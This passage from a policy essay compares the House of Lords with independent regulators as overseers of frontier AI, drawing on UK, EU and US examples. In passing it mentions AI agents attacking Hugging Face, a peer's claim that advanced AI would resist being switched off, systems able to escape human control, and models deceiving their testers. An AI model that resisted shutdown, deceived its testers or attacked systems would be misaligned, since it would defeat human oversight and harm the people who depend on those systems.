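Support among the government's own MPs probably matters more. Writing about Brexit, Russell (2018) argued that Lords defeats mainly allow MPs to decide an issue, and that ministers really need to worry about the Commons. Conservative peers had rebelled in all 14 defeats she discussed, which suggested that some Conservative MPs might rebel too. She added that critics of the Lords could have a point if peers repeatedly resisted the Commons after MPs had rejected their amendments. Peers did this in 2025, and there was no sign of a large Labour revolt in the Commons to help them. In the vote of 22 May, 194 Labour MPs supported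 the government and every opposition party voted against it, according to Beyond the Vote (2025).

### Do the debates change anything?

The superintelligence debates don't appear in these statistics because they involved no votes. Ministers' answers also barely changed. In January they told peers that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. A written answer to Lord Goldsmith on 28 September repeated this policy almost word for word, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in between. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

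The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that such sceptics are looking for the wrong result. It says the September letter matters more as a sign that politicians have begun to treat AI as a security problem than for whether Parliament passes a ban. When security is at stake, governments accept economic costs that they would not accept for ordinary technology policy, and they are less satisfied with voluntary promises from companies.

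Burnham's change of tone in November fits that argument, but it doesn't show that peers changed his mind. His office attributed his concern to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and it mentioned a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Peers had been quoting many of the same warnings since January. They may have made the subject respectable enough for a prime minister to take up, which would be a real service but very hard to prove. The institute's private briefings, based on its own tests, seem to have had a more direct effect on him than the three debates.

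## Do members of an upper chamber have the knowledge and independence the job needs?

The AI Security Institute could brief Burnham from its own tests, but the peers who debated superintelligence mostly had to rely on what others had told them. Defenders of the House of Lords would reply that its members already know a great deal, as Lord McFall said in 2023. UK Parliament's *Who's in the House of Lords* adds that many members are still active in their fields.

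### Careers, age and attendance

More peers have come from elected politics than from any other career. The Electoral Reform Society (2020), which campaigns for an elected chamber, found that 58% of that summer's new peers had mainly been elected politicians. Once they took their seats, 30% of the House would come from elected politics and another 8% from jobs as political staff or activists. These figures predate the removal of the hereditary peers and the arrival of many of Keir Starmer's nominees. A political career prepares peers well to amend a bill or question a minister, but it doesn't teach them to judge whether a company has tested a model properly.

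No count of peers who have worked in computing or AI is readily available, though the House has some. The clearest case is Lord Tarassenko, the engineer who opposed Baroness Kidron's copyright amendments. The House of Lords Appointments Commission, an independent body that vets nominees and chooses a few itself, picked him in 2024 for his work on machine learning in healthcare. According to its *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025), the Commission also picked Baroness Freeman, an expert in explaining scientific evidence and risk. Prime ministers can also bring experts into the House as ministers, as Starmer did in 2024 with Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, and Poppy Gustafsson, who had run the cybersecurity company Darktrace. But ministers have to defend government policy, so they add knowledge but little independent scrutiny.

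Even a distinguished engineer may know little about the newest models, because knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly and much of it stays inside the companies. Someone with decades of experience in machine learning can spot a badly designed test, but still has to be shown how an unreleased model behaves with its safeguards off. Lord Tarassenko, too, cited conversations with people at the AI Security Institute when he argued that a moratorium would be unenforceable.

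The former parliamentary lawyer Horne (2026) points out in *The Challenge of Lords Reform* that the median age in the House of Lords is 71 and that there is no retirement age. He cites an estimate that 301 life peers will be 80 or over by the end of this Parliament. Age is a weak guide to what someone knows about AI, since Lord Tarassenko, an AI expert, is 69. But many peers had finished their main careers before ChatGPT came out, so they have never worked with such systems.

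Peers can keep their seats by attending only once a session. Voting figures give a rough idea of how many take part. The largest of the 2025 copyright votes drew 407 peers, about half the House, although others may have been present without voting. That dispute was unusually well publicised, and a much smaller group would handle routine oversight of AI.

### What peers learn in committee

Some of that smaller group have learned about technology by scrutinising it. Few ministers stay with a subject as long as Lord (Chris) Holmes, a former Paralympic swimmer, has. He joined a committee on digital skills in 2014 and the AI committee in 2017. His *Parliament* also lists three years on the science and technology committee and, since 2025, a seat on the communications and digital committee.

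The House of Lords AI committee of 2017 had 13 members, including a sociologist, a broadcaster, a film producer and a bishop, but no AI researcher. The House gave it power to appoint specialist advisers (House of Lords, 2017). Horne, who has worked for committees of both Houses, says that experienced peers are eager to join Lords committees, and that some Commons chairs care as much about publicity as about scrutiny.

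Baroness Owen's career suggests that a peer can be effective on AI without being eminent. She had been an aide to Boris Johnson and was 30 when she entered the House in 2023, and many people asked what had qualified her. In December 2024 a tribunal told the Appointments Commission to release the citation that explained her nomination. Yet the deepfake offences she campaigned for are the clearest success peers have had on AI. She needed to understand the harm and keep pressing ministers, and she could do both without knowing how an image model works.

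Committees have few staff. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had three people working on the inquiry behind *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026): a clerk, a policy analyst and an operations officer. The committee heard 21 witnesses in seven sessions and received 29 written submissions. It acknowledged that it would not find straightforward solutions in the time it had, but still made firm recommendations, including a legal duty on AI developers to disclose what they train on. Lord Tarassenko, one of the committee's 13 members, had voted nine months earlier against Baroness Kidron's attempts to impose such a duty. The inquiry may have changed his mind, or he may have objected only to her wording and timing.

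Committees can also hire outside help. In September 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee advertised for a specialist adviser on the growth of AI companies. Lords committees heard 700 witnesses and published 41 reports in 2024–25, according to WiredGov's *Review of House of Lords committee activity 2024-25* (2025), but nearly all of this work is questioning people and reading what they send. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *House of Lords Reform and Expertise* (2012) urged the House and its members to hire more staff with scientific backgrounds, rather than drawing mainly on people from politics.

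### Who chooses the members

The prime minister decides how many peers to create and how to divide them between the parties. A minister confirmed in UK Parliament's *Life Peers* (2026) that neither the cabinet secretary nor the Cabinet Office's propriety team advises on those questions. Party leaders choose their own nominees. The Appointments Commission then checks them for propriety, which roughly means whether their past conduct would bring the House into disrepute. Starmer (2025), in *House of Lords Appointments*, said that the parties are responsible for judging whether a nominee is suitable. A prime minister can overrule the Commission even on propriety, as Johnson did when he gave a peerage to Peter Cruddas, a Conservative donor.

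The Commission has a stronger role in filling a few crossbench seats. Members of the public apply, and three commissioners interview the shortlisted candidates (House of Lords Appointments Commission, 2024). This is the closest the House comes to recruiting for expertise, and it happens rarely, according to the Commission's annual report.

| Route into the House | Who chooses | New life peers, 2020 to early 2025 |
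|---|---|---|
| Party nominee | Party leaders | 166 |
| Crossbencher with a record of public service | Prime minister | 16 |
| Crossbencher who applied | Appointments Commission | 6 |

The Commission therefore chose about 3% of new life peers. In 2012 David Cameron had capped its nominations at two a year as a temporary measure, according to the Jersey Evening Post. Lord McFall asked Rishi Sunak to reconsider this cap. Under it, the Commission could have filled about ten seats in those five years, but it filled six. Lifting the cap would achieve little unless prime ministers also had to accept a minimum number of nominees. In 2025 ministers would not say how many nominees they wanted that year (UK Parliament, *Life Peers*, 2025).

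There is no shortage of candidates, since 379 people applied in the 15 months to March 2025. But the Commission might struggle to tell which of them really understood frontier AI, because it spent less than £62,000 in 2024–25, which wouldn't buy much specialist advice.

Recent appointments have been heavily partisan. Labour supplied 30 of the 38 names on the December 2024 list. A year later Starmer put forward 25 of another 34, according to Coast FM's *Ex-Olympic swimmer Sharron Davies and former chief of staff to Rachel Reeves* (2025). A further 26 people received peerages as he left office in July 2026 (PoliticsHome, *Sadiq Khan To Join The House Of Lords*, 2026). Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, calculates that Starmer appointed at least 66% more peers a year than Cameron had. In *Starmer's Lords legacy is his leadership in microcosm*, Brake adds that a larger share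 of Starmer's appointments had come from his own party than under any previous prime minister, until he gave life peerages to 26 former hereditary peers, most of them Conservative.

Horne puts the total under Starmer at 148. That probably overstates how many Starmer chose himself, because the House of Lords Library counts nominations that a prime minister inherits from a predecessor, and Sunak had left a list in July 2024. Labour also came to power with far fewer peers than the Conservatives. A party list can still include useful people. For example, Labour's list of May 2026 gave a life peerage to Viscount Stansgate, a hereditary peer who had served on the science and technology committee (UK government's *Citations for peerages* (2026)).

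A prime minister can't dismiss peers who disobey, such as the Labour rebels on copyright, but can appoint more peers to outvote them. Brake expects peers to hesitate to resist a future Reform UK government that might create 200 new ones. If the House had real power over AI companies, a government that wanted a model approved would have an extra reason to appoint more peers. Canada limits this danger by fixing the number of Senate seats, allowing only a few extra. In 2016 it introduced an independent board to suggest candidates for vacancies, though the prime minister doesn't have to accept them.

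### Jobs and shares outside Parliament

Most members of the House of Lords receive a daily allowance instead of a salary, and many have other jobs. Their code of conduct requires them to list relevant interests in a public register and declare them when they speak. It also forbids them from taking payment for parliamentary advice or influence. A member who works for an AI company may therefore speak about AI policy, but may not use the House to win special treatment for that company.

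Some peers break these rules. In November 2025 the House's Conduct Committee recommended suspending Lord Dannatt, a former head of the army, for four months and Lord Evans of Watford for five. The investigations followed reporting by the *Guardian*. Neither case was about AI, but lobbyists would have much more reason to court peers if the House had a say over frontier models.

James Drayson runs Locai Labs, a small British company that adapts open-source AI models and has a rival to ChatGPT. When he gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, he declared that his chairman was a member of the House of Lords. Baroness Kennedy, a Labour peer on the committee, added that the chairman was his father. James Drayson argued that Britain needed its own AI models and that the government had a vital role in achieving this. The Lords communications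 committee has since recommended that ministers give priority to British models, which could help companies like Locai. Lord Drayson isn't a member of that committee, and chairing such a company breaks no rule. But if the House decided which models companies could release, he would have a stake in decisions about his own firm and its competitors.

Baroness Kennedy also had an interest to declare, having once sat on a Microsoft advisory board on human rights. She had seen how hard it was to control surveillance technology after a company had sold it, and she used that experience to press the witnesses on what companies do before they release a product. A rule against all industry connections would have excluded her, along with most people who have recent experience of frontier AI. Disclosure is a reasonable safeguard for a committee that only gives advice. Members of a body that licensed models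 would need to sell their shares, give up their industry posts and stay out of the industry for some time after leaving the body.

Peers' expertise can also be hard to separate from their interests. Lord Knight, who sits on the communications committee, told peers in 2024 that he had links to four organisations that use AI products or advise others on using them, though none developed language models (Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024)). In the copyright dispute, Baroness Kidron and Lord Berkeley knew from their own careers how film-makers and composers earn a living, but they also belonged to professions that stood to gain. Peers fought harder over copyright than over any other AI question, which may be partly because so many of them have friends and careers in the arts.

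### Briefings from campaigners

Peers have no budget for research staff, so outside groups often supply the facts. Lord Fairfax opened his speech on superintelligence in January 2026 by thanking ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, for helping him prepare it. Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026) shows that he quoted the head of MI5 and cited warnings from leading researchers and AI executives, material that many peers would have struggled to gather alone. He had been interested in the subject since his twenties, so ControlAI had little need to persuade him that it mattered.

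But all three of his requests to ministers suited ControlAI's campaign. He described the group only as "a company working in this area", so listeners didn't learn that it wanted the prohibition he was about to propose. He also stated as fact that advanced AI systems would not let people switch them off, and illustrated this with the film *Ex Machina*. An adviser with no campaign to promote might have asked him for better evidence.

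Other speakers raised quite different worries and some doubted the danger, so the briefing didn't control the debate. The greater risk is that well-organised groups decide which questions peers discuss. Companies and industries do this too. During the copyright dispute, more than 400 people from the creative industries signed a letter supporting the amendments, while AI founders and investors joined some academics in an open letter against them. Peers could require speakers to say what any group that helped them is campaigning for. Independent researchers would help more, since they could check every side's claims.

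### Would judgement and good advisers be enough?

Many people would say that an overseer of AI needs judgement and good advisers more than technical skill, just as judges decide medical negligence cases without medical degrees. Britain's experience with embryo research supports this view. Mary Warnock, who chaired the committee of inquiry, was a philosopher, and Baroness Deech, who later chaired the licensing authority, had taught law at Oxford. But Warnock's committee included a developmental biologist, Anne McLaren, and Deech's authority could inspect clinics and refuse them licences.

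This reply is strongest when the job is to hold people accountable for their decisions. Baroness Kennedy didn't need to read computer code to ask whether developers should have specific legal duties to avoid risks to human rights. The reply also works when peers are judging the law instead of a model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers can pass liability to weaker companies that use their systems, a point that lawyers and witnesses can establish without technical tests.

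Advisers can help members ask better questions, but they can't make anyone answer them. On 11 September 2026 Lord Goldsmith asked what discussions ministers were having with other governments about regulating superintelligence. The reply, published on UK Parliament's written questions and answers website, came 17 days later. It described international cooperation in general terms and mentioned the AI Security Institute's work with its foreign counterparts, but identified no talks on regulating superintelligence. MPs have the same difficulty getting information from companies. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to examine models and of independent checks on companies' safety claims.

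Assessing a particular model also requires people who can test it. One witness told the human rights committee that most models underlying AI products have "up to 60% hallucinations", meaning false statements that the model presents as true, and that better models don't reduce them. Error rates in fact vary enormously with the model and the questions, so a good adviser would ask which test produced the figure. But to find out how often a particular model makes such errors in, say, a hospital, somebody would have to run it on suitable questions and check the answers.

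Parliament could in theory give people with no technical training the legal power to stop a model, but they would still need evidence to use it well. If they blocked a release based on tests the company had designed, they would be relying on the firm they were supposed to check. If they used someone else's tests, the company's lawyers would attack the methods in court, and the overseers would need their own specialists to defend those methods.

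## How do independent regulators compare?

An independent regulator can employ the specialists that an upper chamber lacks. Parliament can also give it the right to enter a company's premises and the power to stop activities its inspectors find there. But ministers can cut a regulator's funding or replace its head, whereas a peer with a seat for life is much harder to threaten. The companies a regulator oversees can also capture it, so that it serves their interests.

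### What keeps a regulator independent?

A regulator normally gets its authority from a statute that sets its purpose, lists its powers and lasts until the legislature repeals it. A body that a minister creates without a statute is less secure, because the next minister can close it or change its job just as easily.

The statute usually protects the commissioners too. They serve fixed terms, and ministers may dismiss them early only for reasons such as misconduct or neglect of duty. Staggered terms also slow a new government's efforts to gain control. If five commissioners serve five-year terms and one term ends every year, a new government needs about three years to appoint a majority.

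Many regulators charge fees to the companies they oversee, so they depend less on the finance ministry. This would be awkward for frontier AI, because the regulator would depend on only a handful of developers for its fees. If it charged for each model it approved, it would lose income whenever it refused one. A levy based on company size would avoid that loss.

Regulators also have to give reasons for their decisions, and people can challenge those decisions in court. British judges generally ask whether a regulator stayed within its powers, followed a fair procedure and reached a decision that a reasonable body could have reached. They would not decide afresh whether a model was safe. In 2024 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so if Congress wrote a vague definition of a frontier model, judges would settle what it covered.

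These protections can be weaker than they look. In January 2025 British ministers pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, because they wanted it to do more for economic growth. The authority polices large technology companies, yet his interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business.

### Independence on paper and in practice

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi published an influential measure of legal independence in 2002. He read the laws behind European regulators, scored each regulator from 0 to 1 on five matters, and averaged the scores. The five matters were: the position of its head, the position of its board members, its relationship with government and parliament, its control over its money and organisation, and the extent of its powers. In a later comparison of 17 countries and seven sectors, he found that governments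 tend to give more independence to regulators of utilities such as telecommunications, where investors need to trust official promises, than to regulators of food safety or the environment. AI safety has more in common with food safety, so politicians may be reluctant to give its regulator much independence, even though their promises need that independence to be credible.

An average can hide a serious weakness. A regulator that scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 has the same average, 0.6, as one that scores 0.6 on everything. But the first has secure commissioners and hardly any control over its budget. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop argued in 2012 that there was no good reason to give every legal provision a weight fixed in advance. They treated independence as a trait that nobody can observe directly, and used statistics to estimate how strongly each provision indicates it.

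Martino Maggetti asked in 2007 whether legally independent regulators act independently. He looked at their relations with politicians and with the industries they regulate, including how often people moved between jobs at the regulators and jobs in politics or industry. He found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice, which also depended on an agency's age, the number of political actors who could block changes to it, and its membership of a European network of regulators.

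Hanretty and Koop reached a more encouraging conclusion in 2013. They used turnover among agency heads as a sign of political interference, and found that legal protection makes a difference, as does the general strength of the rule of law. The two conclusions are compatible, since legal protection can help without being enough. Turnover is also a narrow measure, because it misses regulators who keep their jobs by avoiding conflict.

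Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied more than 700 appointments to top posts at western European regulators and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job where the agency had more legal independence. Politicians who can't give a regulator orders have a stronger reason to appoint someone who will do what they want without being told. A British AI commission with strong legal independence could therefore have the same problem with party appointments as the House of Lords.

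### Embryo research and the 14-day rule

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. At the time, British law barely covered human embryos created in a laboratory. In 1982 ministers asked Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry, and her committee of 16 reported two years later. It recommended a statutory authority to license fertility treatment and embryo research, and a ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

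The 14-day limit falls just before the primitive streak appears, a band of cells that marks where the body will form. Until about then an embryo can still split into twins, which some people took as a sign that it isn't yet an individual. The committee accepted that development is continuous and that it couldn't set a cut-off from biology alone. But it thought the public needed a precise rule, and days are easy to count. Three members still opposed all research on embryos.

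Parliament took another six years to act. In 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to stop embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body. It inspected laboratories without legal power, but scientists had good reason to cooperate while Parliament was considering a ban.

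In 1990 the government gave members of both Houses a free vote between a clause allowing embryo research and one prohibiting it. Peers chose research by 234 to 80, and MPs later did the same by 364 to 193. The Lords helped settle the moral question and then left individual cases to a specialist body.

That body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, began licensing in 1991. Health ministers appoint its members. Doctors and embryo researchers can't chair it and must be in a minority, so the professions it regulates don't control it. Its inspectors visit clinics and laboratories, and it can refuse, suspend or revoke a licence. Anyone who creates or keeps an embryo outside the human body without a licence risks prison. Most of its income comes from fees paid by clinics.

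Parliament has kept the largest decisions for itself. In 2015, both Houses approved regulations permitting mitochondrial donation, which combines genetic material from three people to prevent certain inherited diseases. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority then decided which clinic could offer it and which patients qualified.

Inspection has not prevented every failure. After a court case over missing consent forms, the authority asked clinics to check their records, and 51 of 109 found anomalies. Some couples had to go to court to establish that they were both their child's legal parents. An inspector can check a consent form by reading it, so these failures are a reason to doubt that inspectors would find a hidden fault in an AI model.

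Peers such as Lord Hunt and Lord Clement-Jones cite Warnock because her inquiry turned a bitter moral dispute into rules that most people could accept and under which British research continued. ControlAI's campaign draws on the licensing that followed the inquiry. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones told peers in January 2026 that the campaign's proposals included licences for advanced AI and a duty to demonstrate safety before deployment.

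### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The embryology authority regulates a little over 100 clinics and far fewer research projects, all in Britain. Frontier AI has even fewer developers, but most of them are abroad, and millions of people can use a model within days of its release. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy the model and no regulator can recall it.

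Embryo research also moved slowly enough for Parliament to keep up. Nine years passed between the start of Warnock's inquiry and the authority's first licences. On the same timetable, an AI inquiry that began in January 2026 would lead to the first licences in 2035.

The 14-day rule was easy to accept partly because it did not restrict scientists' work at first. In 1984 they could not keep an embryo alive for that long, and researchers first reported getting close in 2016. Pressure to extend the limit then grew, and in 2024 the authority backed an extension to 28 days. A limit on frontier AI, by contrast, would restrict what companies want to do now.

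AI has no obvious equivalent of the 14th day either. Lawmakers have used thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training. European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose large-scale risks. Officials can check such a figure if they have the company's records. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing, so a model below the threshold today may be more dangerous than one above it two years ago. A regulator with technical staff would need to revise the threshold regularly.

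### When the regulator relies on the company

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but it lets some manufacturers' employees do part of the work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft, and the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

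The aircraft had new software that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated it was climbing too steeply. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know were unaware of the change and agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, the software reacted to false readings from a single sensor, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

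A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had failed to pass on important information. In a company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The FAA was also slow to use its power to stop flights. After the first 737 MAX crash, its own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and others had already done so.

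The FAA belongs to a government department, so it is less independent than some American commissions. But more legal protection from politicians would not have given it the engineers it lacked. An AI regulator would face the same temptation to rely on companies' staff, who know their models best and earn far more than officials. It could reduce the danger by running its own tests on the riskiest capabilities, and by making companies report any significant change they make to a model after it has been tested.

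### Public bodies for AI in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical staff a regulator would need but not the powers. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement of 12 October, said it had more than 100 technical specialists, who were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said ministers had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before their release. A body with a statutory right of access would not need such negotiations, at least with companies that a British court could reach.

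Money is less of a problem. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But little about the institute is fixed, including its place in government. At the end of November, the website footer beneath de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, still described the institute as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By then ministers had reorganised the department, and it no longer existed under that name. De Zoete and Burnikell, who direct the institute, have the prime minister's attention, but no statute protects their jobs.

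The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

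Unlike an ordinary independent regulator, the Commission proposes European laws and promotes European industry, and national governments nominate its members. The AI Office, which does the technical work, is part of the Commission. A commissioner who wants American investment or a trade agreement may hesitate to order a model off the market, even if the AI Office's tests support doing so. Companies can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or change them.

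The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work to the British institute but has a weaker position. The Biden administration created it in the Commerce Department as the AI Safety Institute. Its first director left in early 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, and that June the department renamed it, dropping the word "safety". It tests models through voluntary agreements with companies, on a much smaller budget than the British institute's.

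California's 2025 disclosure law requires large developers to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. Newer laws in California and Illinois use outside audits. An audit can show whether a company did what it promised, but an auditor can't order the company to stop, and a company can pass by keeping promises that were too weak.

### Why an American AI regulator would answer to the president

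In June 2026 the US Supreme Court removed one of the main protections Congress could have offered an AI commission. Since 1914 the law had allowed presidents to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

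In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court sided with Trump by six votes to three and overruled a precedent from 1935. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the constitution gives the executive power to one president, who can answer to voters for how officials use it only if he can remove them. The summary that accompanies the opinion quotes James Madison, who told the first Congress that officers should depend on the president, and the president "on the community". Madison wanted some distance from the public for senators, but not for officials who carry out the law.

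Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" in her dissent, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The disagreement is central to the case for custodians. Roberts sees an official whom the president can't remove as outside democratic control, while supporters of independent agencies think a president who can remove everyone will find it much easier to break the promises Congress wrote into law.

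An AI commission that could block a model would almost certainly fall under the ruling. The Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) gives examples such as issuing binding regulations, deciding cases in-house and suing companies in federal court. The American regulator that ControlAI designed has staggered terms and a limit on each party's seats, but it would do little to restrain a president who could dismiss any commissioner over a decision he disliked.

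The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is an exception for now. The Court upheld the protection of its governors on the same day, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition", as the Congressional Research Service explains. The vote was five to four, according to Texas Public Radio. An AI regulator would have no such history, so Congress could not simply copy the Fed, which economists cite most often as a model of credible commitment.

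The Senate can still refuse to confirm a president's nominees. Congress can also require a minimum number of commissioners to be present for a decision, or a majority large enough to need a vote from the other party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act.

If a president dismissed members of an AI commission, the effect would depend on what companies may do when the commission can't act. Suppose the law requires four votes out of five for any decision, and the president dismisses the two members from the other party. The remaining three can't decide anything. If companies need the commission's permission to release a model, releases stop, and the president has a reason to fill the seats. If companies may release a model unless the commission objects, they can release any model, and a president who favours that has a reason to leave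 the seats empty.

A body that only investigated and reported might keep some protection from removal, because the Court left open the position of agencies that exercise no executive power. But the Court did not define where that power begins, and compulsory inspections of companies might count. Removal protection may therefore be easiest to defend for a body that can publish unfavorable findings but has no power to stop the conduct it reports.

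Britain has no similar constitutional obstacle. Parliament can protect a regulator's members as firmly as it likes, but a later Parliament can remove the protection by passing another law. Peers could delay that law for about a year.

### Proposals for a British AI regulator

Two parliamentary committees called for a statutory AI regulator in the autumn of 2026, and they divided the work differently. The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September, after ten evidence sessions. The committee, chaired by Alex Sobel, the MP behind the bill to ban superintelligence, also wanted to prohibit AI systems powerful enough to escape human control. It found in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that existing regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor keep them off the market.

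The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single independent body to regulate AI across all sectors. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026), the body could test AI systems, require prior approval for high-risk uses, forbid a launch, order a product off the market and punish companies that broke its mandatory codes. It could also order remedies for individuals at low cost to them, which would help people who can't afford to challenge a company in court. Separately, the committee would put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing and make developers submit powerful new models to it.

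The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, saw a smaller gap in the law than some other witnesses did. It told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq. A more common objection, made by Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*, is that one body for all sectors might lack the expertise to understand how AI use differs between, say, healthcare and legal services.

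That is a good reason to leave the use of AI in hospitals to health regulators, but less persuasive for frontier models. A hospital, a bank and a law firm may all use the same model. If that model can deceive its testers, no health or financial regulator is well placed to find out, and asking each of them to try makes little sense.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a clearer division of responsibilities in November. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that the regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, block deployment and suspend services. The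 MPs had heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet those thresholds.

This plan resembles the arrangement that Alesina and Tabellini's models support, in which politicians set the goal and specialists apply it. It also keeps the institute's scientists apart from the officials who punish companies. But the separation would have limited use if the scientists still needed the companies' permission to test, so the plan works best with the Joint Committee's proposal for compulsory submission.

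Lord Holmes proposed a much smaller body, an AI authority that would look for gaps across the existing regulators. He told peers in March 2024 that he did not want a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator", according to Hansard. Companies that developed or used AI would appoint a responsible officer, and ministers could create offences and fines by regulation. Another Conservative peer supported the search for gaps because he had looked through the government's plans and found no list of Britain's regulators and what each one covers.

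Speakers in the same debate disagreed about how official a regulator needs to be. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, supported the bill but thought a large regulator like those for finance and pensions would scare companies away. He suggested that industry could regulate itself, with support from the courts and an independent regulator to enforce common standards. That might work for everyday uses of AI, but for frontier models it would leave much of the judgement to the companies, roughly as happens now.

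By 2026, Lord Holmes had lost patience with what he called a "wait and see" approach (Holmes, 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*). He still wanted general principles and a cross-sector law. Lord Harper, a fellow Conservative and former minister, disagreed in a debate that Lord Holmes had secured in June. Harper (2026) opposed a single regulator and wanted existing regulators to apply a set of principles to AI, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation.

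The government's policy is still closer to Lord Harper's, although ministers' language has changed. In his October statement, Narayan said that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks, but he announced no regulator. He promised more use of AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems, plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and work on technology for checking developers' claims. He was also considering whether to make organisations report near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, would coordinate the wider work and report directly to the prime minister. Although Lord Vallance is a peer with scientific standing, he holds this role because the prime minister appointed him to it.

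Burnham's call in November for independent checks on developers went a little further, but he only asked the companies to be open and offered them the institute's help, according to 10 Downing Street. The cyber bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not give the institute a right to test models.

The table below compares a British regulator with the powers that the two committees want against the House of Lords as it is now.

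| Job | Proposed independent regulator | House of Lords |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Could demand models and evidence by law, though enforcement abroad would be difficult | Can summon witnesses and papers but rarely enforces this, and has no right to enter a laboratory |
| Assessing risk | Could use its own specialists and the AI Security Institute's tests, but might come to depend on companies' staff | Can judge laws and policies but can't test a model |
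| Delaying or forbidding | Could pause training, block a release or suspend a service, subject to challenge in court | Can delay most bills for about a year and reject regulations, but can't stop a company |
| Being held to account | Would have to give reasons and answer to courts and Parliament, though ministers would probably choose its leaders | Can make ministers explain themselves, and MPs can overrule it, but voters can't remove its members |

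## How have legislatures overseen dangerous or secret technology?

A regulator answerable to Parliament would report to MPs and peers who couldn't check most of its evidence. If the evidence concerned a model that could help build a weapon, most of them might have no right to see it. Legislatures have had the same difficulty overseeing nuclear weapons and intelligence agencies. In one case, 18 elected politicians gained far more power over a technology than any parliamentary committee has over AI today.

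### Civilian custody of the bomb

In 1946 the US Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its five civilian members control over making and keeping nuclear weapons. An earlier bill, drafted in the War Department, would have made it very hard for the president to dismiss the people in charge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, President Truman privately withdrew his support for that bill, and the one Congress passed instead let him remove commissioners. The commissioners therefore lacked the protection from dismissal that supporters of independent agencies usually want.

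The commission held the bombs, so it could prevent the military from using them simply by keeping them. Nobody had to discover a plan and then order the generals to abandon it. But the president could tell the commission to hand weapons over, which in practice left him in control of their use, as The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains.

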